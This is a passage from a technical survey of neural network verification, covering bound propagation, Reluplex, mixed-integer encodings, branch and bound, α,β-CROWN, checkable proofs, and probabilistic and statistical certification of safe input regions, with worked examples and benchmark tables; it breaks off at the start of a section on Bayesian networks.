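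The slope α affects the bound when the calculation uses a lower line. Suppose that x1 lies between 0.5 and 1 and x2 still ranges from −1 to 1. Setting α to 0 for both neurons, or to 1 for both, gives a lower bound of 0 on y1. With α = 1 for z1 and α = 1/3 for z2, the lower lines add up to (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, which gives a lower bound of 1, the true minimum. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for good slopes without risking a false result.

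Bound propagation is sound because every step includes all the values the network can produce, but it is incomplete because some steps also include values the network cannot produce. On the square, both intervals and the linear relaxation would return "unknown" for the true property y1 ≤ 6.5. The gap between these bounds and the true values can be large in practice, since loose bounds in one layer loosen the relaxation in the next. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example for small MNIST classifiers. In L-infinity, the best lower bound from the incomplete methods they compared was less than half the exact value.

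### Reluplex and splitting on demand

Reluplex is an SMT solver that Katz and colleagues built around simplex, the classic algorithm for linear programming. Simplex gives every variable a value and repeatedly repairs values that are outside their bounds. Reluplex represents each ReLU neuron by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. It allows their values to violate the ReLU function temporarily and repairs them later.

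Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that equals x when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex checks whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every variable at 0 and raises the output to 0.5, then raises the first neuron's output to 0.5 to keep the linear equations true. This neuron's incoming value is still 0, so Reluplex raises that to 0.5 too, then the network's input, and finally sets the value entering the second neuron to −0.5. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has shown that the output can lie in this range without considering any on/off cases.

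After five failed repairs to the same neuron, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. It also tightens bounds as it goes, which can show that other neurons are stable and need no split. If a contradiction stems from an earlier split, the solver can undo several splits at once.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. With a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight simple queries, the commercial solver Gurobi solved three, and none of four general SMT solvers solved more than two. After Reluplex had split on about 10% of the neurons, bound tightening often fixed all the others as active or inactive.

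Reluplex proved, for instance, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. It also found an input on which one network's output differed from that of the lookup table the networks were meant to replace. A property about distant, slower aircraft took much longer to check. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, with an average of 2.7 hours and about 37,000 splits each, far fewer than 2^300 cases, and timed out on four more.

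Proof time also depended on the size of the region. Proving local robustness around one test input took 6 seconds for an L-infinity distance of 0.01 and about four hours for a distance of 0.1. A larger region usually makes more neurons unstable.

### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming extends linear programming with variables that must be whole numbers. An unstable neuron with incoming value h, output z and bounds l < 0 < u needs one such variable, δ, and these constraints:

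- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ h
- z ≤ uδ
- z ≤ h − l(1 − δ)
- δ is 0 or 1

If δ = 0, the first and third constraints force z = 0, and the second allows this only if h ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force z = h, and the first allows this only if h ≥ 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU function exactly. The verifier adds constraints for the input region and the negation of the postcondition, and a general-purpose solver looks for a solution, which would be a counterexample.

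Verifying y1 ≤ 6.5 in the small network requires binary variables only for z1 and z2, because z3 is stable and z4 does not affect y1. The largest value of y1 is 6 when both neurons are on, 6 when only z2 is on, 2 when only z1 is on, and 0 when both are off. All four values are below 6.5, so the property holds.

Tjeng and colleagues note that if δ can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints become the usual convex relaxation of a ReLU neuron. The relaxation's upper edge is the same line as in bound propagation, so the relaxed problem again gives 7 for the small network. A mixed-integer solver starts from this relaxation and fixes binary variables until it has settled every case.

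The bounds l and u strongly affect speed. Tight bounds tighten the relaxation, and a neuron shown to be stable needs no binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues first compute fast interval bounds, then use linear programming only for neurons that might still be unstable. They also compute the bounds over the small region around each image rather than over all possible images, which reduced the average time per image on one MNIST network from 58 seconds to 3.5 seconds.

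Their measurements show that the total number of neurons is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The table gives averages per image for MNIST networks at an L-infinity distance of 0.1.

| Network and training | ReLU neurons | Possibly unstable | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained with certified bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, trained with certified bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
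| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Fully connected, trained on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected, trained with a semidefinite relaxation | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one took almost 40 times as long to verify. Training therefore affects how hard a network is to verify, which the worst-case theorems cannot show. The slowest network has only 500 neurons, but about 60% of them may be unstable. Time also depended on how many rival labels the bounds could rule out before the solver started, and they ruled out none for the slowest network.

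Exact verification can also find adversarial examples that attacks miss. On an MNIST network tested at a distance of 0.4, a strong gradient-based attack found errors or adversarial examples for 39.2% of the test images. The best earlier certification method could only guarantee that the true figure was at most 62.5%. Exact verification showed that it was 49.0%.

### Branch and bound

Reluplex and mixed-integer solvers both split a problem into cases and use relaxed problems to close some of them early. Branch and bound makes this the general procedure, with any splitting rule and any sound bounding method:

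1. Compute a bound for the whole region.
2. Close the case if the bound proves the property, and stop if a concrete input violates it.
3. Otherwise split the case in two, either by halving the range of an input or by fixing an unstable neuron on in one case and off in the other.
4. Repeat until no open case remains.

Splitting once on whether z1 is active proves that y1 ≤ 6.5. If z1 is active, it equals x1 + x2 exactly, and relaxing only z2 gives y1 ≤ 2.5x1 − 0.5x2 + 3, which is at most 6. If z1 is inactive, it equals 0, and the same relaxation gives y1 ≤ 1.5x1 − 1.5x2 + 3, which is also at most 6.

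The same calculation works for a smaller or larger square around the origin. All biases in this network are zero, so if both inputs lie between −r and r, every bound is r times its value on the original square. The largest r for which each method can prove y1 ≤ 5 is therefore 5 divided by that method's upper bound on y1 over the original square.

| Method | Upper bound on y1 over the square | Certified radius for y1 ≤ 5 |
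|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 8 | 0.625 |
| Linear relaxation | 7 | 0.714 |
| Linear relaxation with one split on z1 | 6 (exact) | 0.833 (exact) |

All three radii are valid certificates. The first, computed with intervals, is only three quarters of the true radius, so a reader who sees it alone might underestimate the network's robustness.

The choice of split affects how much the bound improves. Splitting on z2 leaves a bound of 7 in the case where z2 is on, because the error comes from z1. Halving the square at x1 = 0 gives bounds of about 6.67 and 3.33. Halving the first half again at x2 = 0 gives 6.5 and 4, which is just enough. Verifiers therefore estimate the improvement from each possible split before choosing one.

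Splitting on neurons also guarantees completeness, at least in exact arithmetic, because there are finitely many neurons to fix, and once all of them are fixed, a linear program solves the case exactly. Halving inputs does not guarantee completeness. For example, to prove y1 ≤ 6, a verifier must cover the corner x1 = 1, x2 = −1, where the linear relaxation over a small square of side s gives an upper bound of 6 + s/2. This bound stays above 6 however small the square is, although a single split on z1 proves the claim. Input splitting is still useful for networks with few inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu.

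### How α,β-CROWN combines the pieces

α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2025 verification competition, runs branch and bound on a graphics processor. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, its developers describe how the parts fit together. The "α" part adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent, to get the best bound it can. The "β" part makes use of the constraints that come from splits.

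Suppose a neuron is off in one case, so that x1 + x2 ≤ 0, and the verifier needs an upper bound on 2x1 + x2. The maximum over the whole square is 3, at x1 = x2 = 1, but that point violates x1 + x2 ≤ 0. The verifier can subtract β(x1 + x2) for any β ≥ 0. This never makes the expression smaller where x1 + x2 ≤ 0, so the maximum of the new expression over the square is still a valid upper bound for this case. With β = 1, the expression becomes x1, and the bound falls from 3 to 1. The tool again searches for values of β that give a tight bound.

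This avoids solving a linear program for every case. The tool also adds cutting planes, extra constraints that tighten the relaxation. For smaller networks, it can pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver instead.

One weakness was that the tool computed bounds on the hidden neurons once, at the start, and mostly left them unchanged after each split, because updating them took too much computation. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) tightens them with less computation by reusing the linear bounds that the verifier has already computed to cut away parts of the region that need no further work.

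In the small network, the first pass gives y1 ≤ 2x1 − x2 + 4. The property y1 ≤ 6.5 can fail only where this bound exceeds 6.5, that is, where 2x1 − x2 > 2.5. Within the square, that requires x1 > 0.75 and x2 < −0.5, so the verifier can shrink the region to a box with 1/32 of the original area. In this box, z2 is always on and x1 + x2 lies between −0.25 and 0.5. Repeating the linear relaxation with these bounds gives y1 ≤ 6.17, which proves the property without splitting.

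Shrinking the box in this way is called relaxed clipping. Complete clipping uses the linear constraints directly to tighten the bounds on individual neurons, which takes more computation but can give better bounds. Zhou and colleagues report that their method did these calculations more than 880 times faster per round than Gurobi, even when they stopped Gurobi after ten iterations. The table compares α,β-CROWN without clipping and with complete clipping on three benchmarks that use input splitting.

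| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | Subproblems with clipping | Time without clipping | Time with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (stability of learned controllers) | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s |
| acasxu (collision avoidance) | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys (networks inside computer systems) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

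The 96% reduction in subproblems on the first benchmark saved only about a quarter of the time, because each remaining subproblem took much longer. On nn4sys, complete clipping was slower overall, while a version of relaxed clipping took 1,166 seconds. Zhou and colleagues note that the results without clipping come from the 2024 competition, so the differences in time may partly reflect different hardware.

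The gain is clearer where the tool would otherwise run out of time. On the hardest of three control problems, which concerns a drone, complete clipping proved the property in 29 hours, while α,β-CROWN had no answer after three days either without clipping or with relaxed clipping. On a set of image-classification problems from TinyImageNet, where the tool splits on neurons, clipping raised the number of verified cases from 135 to 140, out of at most 157.

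### Relaxations that link the neurons

Branch and bound needs so many cases because the linear relaxation bounds each unstable neuron separately and ignores most of the constraints between neurons. Semidefinite relaxations keep more of these constraints. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) starts by writing a neuron's input h as p − q, where p and q are nonnegative. The neuron's output is p when pq = 0.

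Products such as pq are difficult for solvers, so the relaxation gives each product of two variables its own entry in a matrix. If these entries come from actual neuron values, none of them is negative and the matrix is positive semidefinite, which roughly means that no weighted sum of the variables can have a negative square. The relaxation requires both properties, which make the matrix doubly non-negative, but it doesn't require the entries to come from actual neuron values. Adding that requirement would close the gap but make the problem NP-hard again.

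The doubly non-negative relaxation is strictly tighter than the semidefinite relaxation that earlier verifiers scaled up, but its matrix is too large for standard solvers at practical sizes. Writing the matrix as a product of smaller ones is a common remedy that speeds up the search, but the search may stop at a value below the relaxation's true maximum, which is not a valid upper bound on the network's output. The verifier therefore needs separate evidence that it has found the maximum. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, explain that the usual way of obtaining this evidence fails here because the non-negativity constraints allow many sets of multipliers. They propose a procedure that searches these sets for one that proves the solution optimal, and present it as a step towards scalable verification.

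### What a checkable proof contains

A counterexample is easy to check, but tools usually provide no similarly checkable evidence for a "proved" verdict. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues required a tool that claimed a violation to demonstrate it. If tools disagreed and none produced a valid counterexample, the organisers accepted "proved" as correct. Katz and colleagues had already listed externally checkable proofs as future work in 2017, because rounding errors kept their solver from fully guaranteeing soundness.

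To make a "proved" verdict checkable, a verifier can write out its tree of cases and, for each final case, the multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. For y1 ≤ 6.5 in the small network, the proof has two final cases, both starting from y1 = z1 + 3z2:

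- **z1 on:** Use z1 = x1 + x2. Add 3 times z2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, 2.5 times x1 ≤ 1, and 0.5 times −x2 ≤ 1. The result is y1 ≤ 6.
- **z1 off:** Use z1 = 0. Add 3 times the same bound on z2, 1.5 times x1 ≤ 1, and 1.5 times −x2 ≤ 1. The result is again y1 ≤ 6.

A checker confirms that the two cases cover every possibility, that each constraint follows from the network or the input region, and that no multiplier on an inequality is negative. It then adds up the constraints, each scaled by its multiplier, and compares the result with 6.5. This takes only simple arithmetic, so the checker can be a short program, and it does not depend on how the verifier chose its splits or multipliers. The bound on z2 relies on x1 − x2 lying between −2 and 2, so the checker must confirm that too. It can easily recompute interval bounds like these, but tighter bounds on hidden neurons need their own multipliers.

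Any non-negative multipliers produce a valid inequality, so small rounding errors in them may weaken the bound slightly but don't invalidate it. The checker can calculate the resulting bound exactly, and the proof still succeeds unless the errors use up the margin, which is 0.5 here.

Producing such a proof should add little work to the search. When simplex shows that a case has no solution, it also produces suitable multipliers, and the values of α and β play the same role in bound propagation. Storage can be a bigger problem. For the ACAS Xu property that needed about 37,000 splits per network, a proof with 1,000 multipliers per final case would take up roughly 300 megabytes per network. Checking it in exact arithmetic would also be slow for its size, since Katz and colleagues estimate that exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower than floating point. But the checker goes through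 each final case only once, whereas the solver may need millions of simplex steps to find the proof.

Some proofs will probably be far too long to store. If every true specification had a short proof that a program could check quickly, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. Reducing the number of subproblems, as clipping does, can make proofs shorter and faster to find, but the proof must then also justify each part of the region that the verifier cut away.

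## Certifying the share of inputs that are safe

An exact verifier disproves a property as soon as it finds one counterexample, however rare counterexamples are. In the small two-input network, the property "y1 is at most 5" is false, because y1 is 6 at x1 = 1, x2 = −1. But the inputs that violate it lie in a region next to that corner with an area of 5/72, in a square of area 4, so an input drawn uniformly from the square violates the property with probability 5/288, or about 1.7%.

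Quantitative verification measures how much of the region is safe. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define a quantitative property by an input region X, a set of acceptable outputs Y and a proportion p. The preimage of Y is the set of inputs that the network maps into Y, and the property holds if

vol(preimage of Y within X) / vol(X) ≥ p

For y1 ≤ 5 on the square, the ratio is 283/288, so the property holds for p = 0.98 and fails for p = 0.99.

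A ratio of volumes treats every input in the region as equally likely, an assumption that needs justifying in each application. If x1 and x2 took only the values −1 and 1, with equal probability, the failure rate would be 25%, because one of the four corners is bad. An attacker who can choose the input will choose that corner every time. The 1.7% figure is useful only if the inputs are roughly uniformly distributed.

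### Why computing the share is hard

Finding one counterexample in a ReLU network is already NP-hard. Computing the share of inputs that are safe is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) cites an earlier proof that computing the share is #P-hard even when the inputs are uniformly distributed.

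An encoding like the one for 3-SAT shows why. For a formula with 20 variables, the network has 20 inputs between 0 and 1. Its first ReLU layers round each input to 0 or 1, except in a band that can be made as thin as necessary, and the later layers evaluate the formula. Each of the 1,048,576 assignments then occupies an equal share of the input region. The number of satisfying assignments is the share of inputs that make the formula true, multiplied by 1,048,576 and rounded to the nearest whole number.

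The exact share of safe inputs is hard to compute, but about 38,000 random inputs are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence, whatever the size of the network. However, such an estimate cannot distinguish a formula with one satisfying assignment from a formula with none.

### Building a safe region from polytopes

One way to prove a lower bound on the share is to construct a region in which every input is safe and measure its volume. Linear relaxation can provide such a region. For the small network, it gave the bound y1 ≤ 2x1 − x2 + 4 everywhere on the square, so every input with 2x1 − x2 ≤ 1 satisfies y1 ≤ 5. These inputs form a polytope, a region with flat sides, that fills 3/4 of the square.

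The lower lines of the relaxation give an upper bound on the safe share. With both slopes set to 1, they give y1 ≥ 4x1 − 2x2, so every input with 4x1 − 2x2 > 5 is unsafe. These inputs form a triangle that fills 1/64 of the square. The safe share is therefore between 75% and 98.4%, and we know this before any neuron is split.

Splitting closes the gap, but the best neuron to split on may differ from the best one for a worst-case bound, which was z1. Splitting on z1 raises the proved share from 3/4 to 8/9, while splitting on z2 raises it to 33/35, or about 94%. Splitting on z2 helps more because z2 has three times the weight in y1, so its relaxation causes larger errors over much of the square. Splitting on both neurons gives the exact share, 283/288.

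Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, automate this procedure in a tool called PREMAP2. It extends PREMAP, an earlier tool from Kwiatkowska's group. To under-approximate a preimage, PREMAP2 works as follows:

1. Draw random inputs from the region and run the network on them.
2. Compute a linear lower bound on how far the output is from violating the specification. The inputs for which this bound is at least zero form a polytope of safe inputs. Adjust the slopes of the relaxation so that the polytope contains as many of the samples as possible.
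3. Estimate from the samples what fraction of the safe inputs the polytope covers. Stop if it reaches the target, usually 90%.
4. Otherwise, take the part of the region where the estimated safe volume exceeds the covered volume by the most, and draw more samples there if few remain.
5. Choose an unstable neuron and split that part in two according to the neuron's state.
6. Use the split to tighten the bounds on other neurons, in earlier layers as well as later ones. Compute a new polytope for each half and return to step 3.

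The polytopes never overlap, and the user can stop the tool at any time and still have a valid safe region.

PREMAP split on the neuron that divided its samples most evenly. PREMAP2 instead chooses based on an estimate of how much error each neuron's relaxation adds to the bound on the output, and this was the most valuable of the changes that Björklund and colleagues tested. PREMAP's rule was partly meant to conserve samples, because PREMAP drew them all at the start, and halving 10,000 samples ten times would leave only about ten in each part. PREMAP2 can draw new samples by hit-and-run sampling, in which a point inside a polytope repeatedly moves to a random position along a line in a random direction.

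### Branch and bound on probabilities

The tool by Boetius and colleagues instead divides the region into boxes. Bound propagation may show that every input in a box is safe, or that every input is unsafe. If it shows neither, the tool splits the box. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the safe share, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound.

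For y1 ≤ 5, cutting the square into quarters proves three of them safe. Cutting the last quarter into four smaller squares proves another three safe, so at least 15/16 of the inputs are safe after seven boxes. Another round of cuts raises this lower bound to 61/64. A smaller box at the bad corner, with sides of length 1/8, is entirely unsafe, so at most 255/256 of the inputs are safe.

Boxes fit a slanted boundary poorly, and no finite number of them would give exactly 283/288. But the probability of a box is often easy to calculate. If the inputs are independent, it is the product of the probabilities that each input falls in its range. This works for many distributions besides the uniform one and needs no random samples, so the result is a proved probability bound.

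The method can also verify statements that combine several probabilities, such as demographic parity, a fairness criterion that compares how often a network approves people from two groups. The criterion may require the disadvantaged group's approval rate to be at least 80% of the other group's. Suppose the method proves that the disadvantaged group's rate lies between 0.50 and 0.52 and the other group's between 0.60 and 0.62. The ratio is then at least 0.50/0.62, or about 0.81, so the criterion holds.

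Boetius and colleagues report that their tool is much faster than earlier tools with the same kind of guarantee. On a robustness study of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner. It also took under a minute to solve fairness problems that FairSquare could not solve in 15 minutes. These problems have few input variables, which suits input splitting.

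### Patches on traffic signs

Björklund and colleagues compared PREMAP2 with PREMAP and the box-splitting tool on images of traffic signs. They placed a rectangular patch, between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels, at a random position on each 32 by 32 image. Every pixel in the patch could take any colour while the rest of the image stayed fixed, which gave 27 free values for the smallest patch and 108 for the largest. Each tool had ten minutes on one graphics card to cover at least 90% of the patch colourings that leave the label unchanged.

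| Tool | Network | Reached the target, all cases | Reached the target, hard cases | Average time, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | Fully connected | 50% | 32% | 310 s |
| PREMAP | Convolutional | 36% | 30% | 392 s |
| PREMAP2 | Fully connected | 85% | 79% | 109 s |
| PREMAP2 | Convolutional | 70% | 68% | 204 s |
| Box splitting | Fully connected | 29% | 4% | 396 s |
| Box splitting | Convolutional | 13% | 5% | 488 s |

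In the hard cases, where at least one tool needed to split, PREMAP2 succeeded 2.3 to 2.5 times as often as PREMAP. The convolutional network is harder because its first layer alone has 28,800 ReLU neurons, compared with 900 in the whole fully connected network. Patches near the centre of the image, where the sign is, also took longer than patches near the edge.

These results are impressive for a method that proves every polytope safe, but they are weak evidence of how the network would handle a real sticker. Most uniformly random colourings look like coloured noise. In a 3 by 3 patch, the probability that all 27 values fall in the brightest tenth of their range is 10^−27. The network could therefore misclassify the sign with every nearly white sticker, and the safe share would still round to 100%. An attacker would choose such a sticker, and graffiti or glare could produce similar colours.

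PREMAP2 offers two partial remedies. A user can restrict the region, as Björklund and colleagues do when they simulate a sunbeam on a stop sign by allowing the pixels in a triangle only to become brighter. A user can also give some inputs more weight than others, as in one experiment where the weights favour patches no brighter than the rest of a dark photograph. Both remedies require the user to choose a suitable region or weights, and no verifier can check that choice.

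The safe share can also show which parts of an image matter to the network. Björklund and colleagues moved a 4 by 4 patch across each image and ranked the positions by how many colourings changed the label. On test images made of one traffic sign and three unrelated pictures, every position this measure highlighted lay on the sign. For about a fifth of the images, though, they found no colouring at any position that changed the label.

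### Proved regions with sampled volumes

PREMAP2 proves deterministically that every input in its polytopes is safe, but it estimates their volume, and therefore the share of inputs they cover, from random samples. Computing a polytope's volume exactly is #P-hard in general, even for a box cut by a single plane. It is easy in two dimensions, so Kwiatkowska and Zhang's 94.3% for y1 ≥ y2 is based on an exact area, while the shares from the patch experiments are statistical estimates.

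Björklund and colleagues estimate the sampling error by bootstrapping, which recalculates the volume many times from random selections of the same samples. With 2,000 samples, most of their 90% confidence intervals were less than one percentage point wide. Bootstrap intervals are approximate, so they have no guaranteed error rate for a finite number of samples.

One of their fairness experiments shows the difference between sampled and proved numbers. For a network with two hidden neurons, box splitting proved that the approval rate for women lay between 0.564 and 0.574. PREMAP2 split both neurons, which gave the exact preimage, but its sampled estimate of the rate averaged 0.584, with a standard deviation of 0.026 across runs. The population model was far from uniform, and weighting the samples reduced the effective sample size to about 4% to 7% of the number drawn.

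On a larger network, box splitting ran out of time, and its bounds were too loose to show whether the approval rates for men and women differed by more than 0.15. Björklund and colleagues conclude from PREMAP2's tighter bounds that the difference always exceeds this threshold. Their average bounds do not quite support this, because the lower bound for men was 0.669 and the upper bound for women was 0.532, so the difference could be as small as 0.137.

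To give PREMAP2's share a guaranteed error rate, one can freeze the polytopes, draw new random inputs and count how many fall inside. But if only the share matters, the polytopes are unnecessary. Every input in them is safe, so running the network on the same new inputs gives a count of safe inputs that is at least as high. The polytopes are worth computing when someone needs to know where the safe inputs are, for example to keep a system inside the safe region or to prove that another component only produces inputs in it.

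### Confidence bounds from random tests

Suppose N independent random inputs produce k failures. The binomial upper bound on the failure rate, at confidence 1 − δ, is the rate q at which the probability of seeing k or fewer failures is δ. If there are no failures, (1 − q)^N = δ, so q = 1 − δ^(1/N), or roughly ln(1/δ)/N.

For y1 ≤ 5, each random input is safe with probability 283/288. A test of 100 inputs therefore has a (283/288)^100, or about 17%, chance of finding no violations. Such a result shows with 99.9% confidence only that the failure rate is below 6.7%. This bound is correct but loose, since the true rate is 1.7%. A typical test of 1,000 inputs would find about 17 failures, which gives an upper bound of about 3.4% at the same confidence level.

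Certifying a very low failure rate takes many tests. Showing with 99.9% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes 6.9 million tests without a failure. For one in a billion, it takes 6.9 billion tests, which would run for about 80 days at 1,000 tests per second.

Proofs can reduce the amount of testing needed. Box splitting has shown that 15/16 of the square is safe, so only the remaining 1/16 needs testing. About 28% of the inputs there violate y1 ≤ 5, so 1,000 tests would typically find about 278 failures. With 99.9% confidence, the failure rate is then below about 32% in that part and below about 2.0% over the whole square. Testing the same number of inputs uniformly across the whole square gave an upper bound of 3.4%.

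Without such a proof, statisticians can estimate how often rare failures occur using methods such as importance sampling and multilevel splitting. Importance sampling draws more inputs from places where failures seem likely and gives each one less weight to compensate. Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. For instance, the property y1 ≤ 5.99 fails on only one input in 576,000. y1 exceeds 5 on 1.7% of inputs, exceeds 5.9 on 1% of those, and exceeds 5.99 on 1% of those. A few thousand samples at each level are enough to estimate the three fractions, and multiplying them gives the failure rate.

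Both methods depend on the network's output to guide them towards failures. In the small network, y1 rises steadily towards the bad corner, so samples with a high y1 lead to samples with a higher y1. Both methods can miss a failure region with no such slope around it, like some of those planted in *SoundnessBench*. The binomial bound is much less efficient but holds wherever the failures lie.

### Conformal prediction and tolerance limits

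The tests above estimate how often the network's output exceeds a given limit, whereas conformal prediction finds a limit that keeps the failure rate at or below a chosen ε. The user runs the network on n calibration inputs and scores each result. The limit is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, counting from the smallest. In classification, the score often measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label. The method then returns every label that scores within the limit, and this set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − ε.

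With 99 calibration inputs and ε = 1%, the limit is the largest calibration score. If a new input comes from the same source, each of the 100 inputs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one exceeds the limit with probability at most 1/100. This bound holds for any network, provided the source of the inputs stays the same.

This 1% is an average over all the calibration sets that the user might have drawn. For the set the user did draw, the limit may be too low. If y1 in the small network is the score, about 37% of calibrations will set a limit that more than 1% of future inputs exceed, because 0.99^99 is about 0.37. A user needs 688 calibration inputs to be 99.9% confident that at most 1% of future inputs will exceed the limit from that calibration. The statistician Samuel Wilks worked out this stronger kind of guarantee, called tolerance limits, in 1942.

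### Safe regions from random forests

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) uses Wilks's result to find regions that are probably almost entirely safe. Its tool, RF-ProVe, runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, on the results. Each tree divides the input region into boxes by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one input variable. RF-ProVe collects the boxes in which every training sample was safe.

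Some of these boxes contain very few samples and look safe only by luck. RF-ProVe therefore draws n new inputs in each such box and keeps the box only if all of them are safe, where n = ln δ / ln R. Marzari and colleagues use δ = 0.001 and R = 0.995, which requires 1,379 inputs. If less than 99.5% of a box is safe, it has at most a 0.1% chance of passing.

An accepted box can still contain failures. In the small network, the box in which x1 ranges over its full width and x2 goes from −0.55 to 1 includes a failure at (1, −0.55), where y1 is 5.1. But failures occupy only about 0.02% of the box, so the box would pass the test about 76% of the time. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows failures in up to 0.5% of the box.

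On two of the three control tasks, the test reduced the unsafe share of the returned volume from about 3.5% to 0.3%. The table compares RF-ProVe with PREMAP on four controllers.

| Task | PREMAP: pieces, coverage, time | RF-ProVe: pieces, coverage, time | Unsafe share of RF-ProVe's region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 15, 90.8%, 12.8 s | 15, 90.5%, 0.3 s | 0.06% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 66, 75.5%, 32 s | 22, 76.8%, 4.5 s | 0.3% |
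| Landing a spacecraft | 97, 75.1%, 85 s | 42, 75.6%, 59 s | 0.3% |
| Joining an aircraft formation | 1,002, 78.7%, 656 s | 136, 90.1%, 66 s | 0.3% |

RF-ProVe was faster than PREMAP on every task and needed no more pieces. However, PREMAP's region contains no unsafe inputs, and the comparison does not include PREMAP2.

RF-ProVe's 99.9% confidence applies to each tested box separately, so if 1,000 boxes were all slightly too unsafe, about one would pass by chance. Making the confidence cover all 1,000 boxes together would take about 2,760 inputs per box, which is only twice as many. RF-ProVe also skips the new test for any box that already contains 1,379 training samples. The forest chose that box because those samples were safe, so they are not an independent test of it.

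Marzari and colleagues also prove a theorem about coverage, but it does not apply to these experiments. It assumes that the safe region is a union of boxes, and it requires far more training samples than the 20,000 they used. At their tree depth, even a network with two inputs would need more than 1.4 million. The coverage figures in the table are therefore estimates from 10,000 random inputs.

### Sampled regions in the search for a proof

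Estimated regions can also help to produce a deterministic certificate. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, do this for controllers of physical systems, such as a robot arm that must not hit a wall. They train a second network, V, to mark a set of states from which the system stays safe forever. The set consists of all states x with V(x) ≤ 0, and it must meet two conditions:

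- Every state in the set satisfies the safety constraint.
- From every state in the set, the controller's next step leads to another state in the set.

If both hold, a system that starts in the set can never leave it, so it never violates the constraint.

Training V requires examples of states that break one of the conditions. Earlier work searched for these states with gradient-based attacks, which tend to find isolated points. Clement and colleagues instead use a random forest, as in RF-ProVe, to estimate whole regions of violations. They draw states from these regions, check each one against both conditions and train V on the real violations. When several rounds pass without a new violation, a mixed-integer solver checks every state. It either proves that both conditions hold or returns a counterexample, which is added to the training data.

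Errors in the estimated regions cannot make the final certificate false. A region that is too large wastes some samples, and a region that the forest misses leaves a violation for the solver to find. The table gives averages over three runs. Of the states from which the controller stays safe in a 100-step simulation, "Certified" is the share that the proved set contains.

| Task | Certified, gradient search | Certified, estimated regions | Time, gradient search | Time, estimated regions |
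|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Model racing car | None within 150 minutes | 61.6% | – | 1,729 s |
| Cart and pole | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

Training was faster on every task, although gradient search times varied widely between runs. The certified set grew substantially only for the robot arm. For the cart and pole it shrank slightly, which Clement and colleagues attribute to curved boundaries that boxes fit badly. Uniform random sampling was not an adequate substitute for the forest. On the robot arm, it produced no verified set within 5,000 training rounds, while the forest produced one in about 2,100.

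V has only two hidden layers of 32 neurons in these experiments, which keeps the solver's task manageable. The proof applies to a ReLU network that approximates the system's motion, so it holds for the real system only if the approximation is exact on the certified set. Clement and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin to account for the approximation error.

They then used the certified set for the racing car as a filter that replaces a steering command if the predicted next state would leave the set. In five simulated runs with randomly placed obstacles, the car crashed every time without the filter and never with it. By the binomial bound, five runs without a crash show with 95% confidence only that the crash rate with the filter is below 45%.

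## Certifying networks whose weights are uncertain

In a Bayesian neural network, the weights follow a probability distribution. Training starts from a prior distribution p(w), which describes the weights before the network has seen any data, and combines it with the training data D by Bayes' rule:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

The result is the posterior distribution. The factor p(D | w) measures how well a network with weights w explains the data. Turning the right-hand side into probabilities means dividing it by its integral over all possible weights, and for neural networks that integral has no usable formula. Researchers therefore approximate the posterior, usually in one of three ways:

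- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) produces a list of weight settings by a guided random walk that visits probable settings more often. It assumes nothing about the posterior's shape and becomes exact as the walk gets longer, but it is hard to run on large networks.
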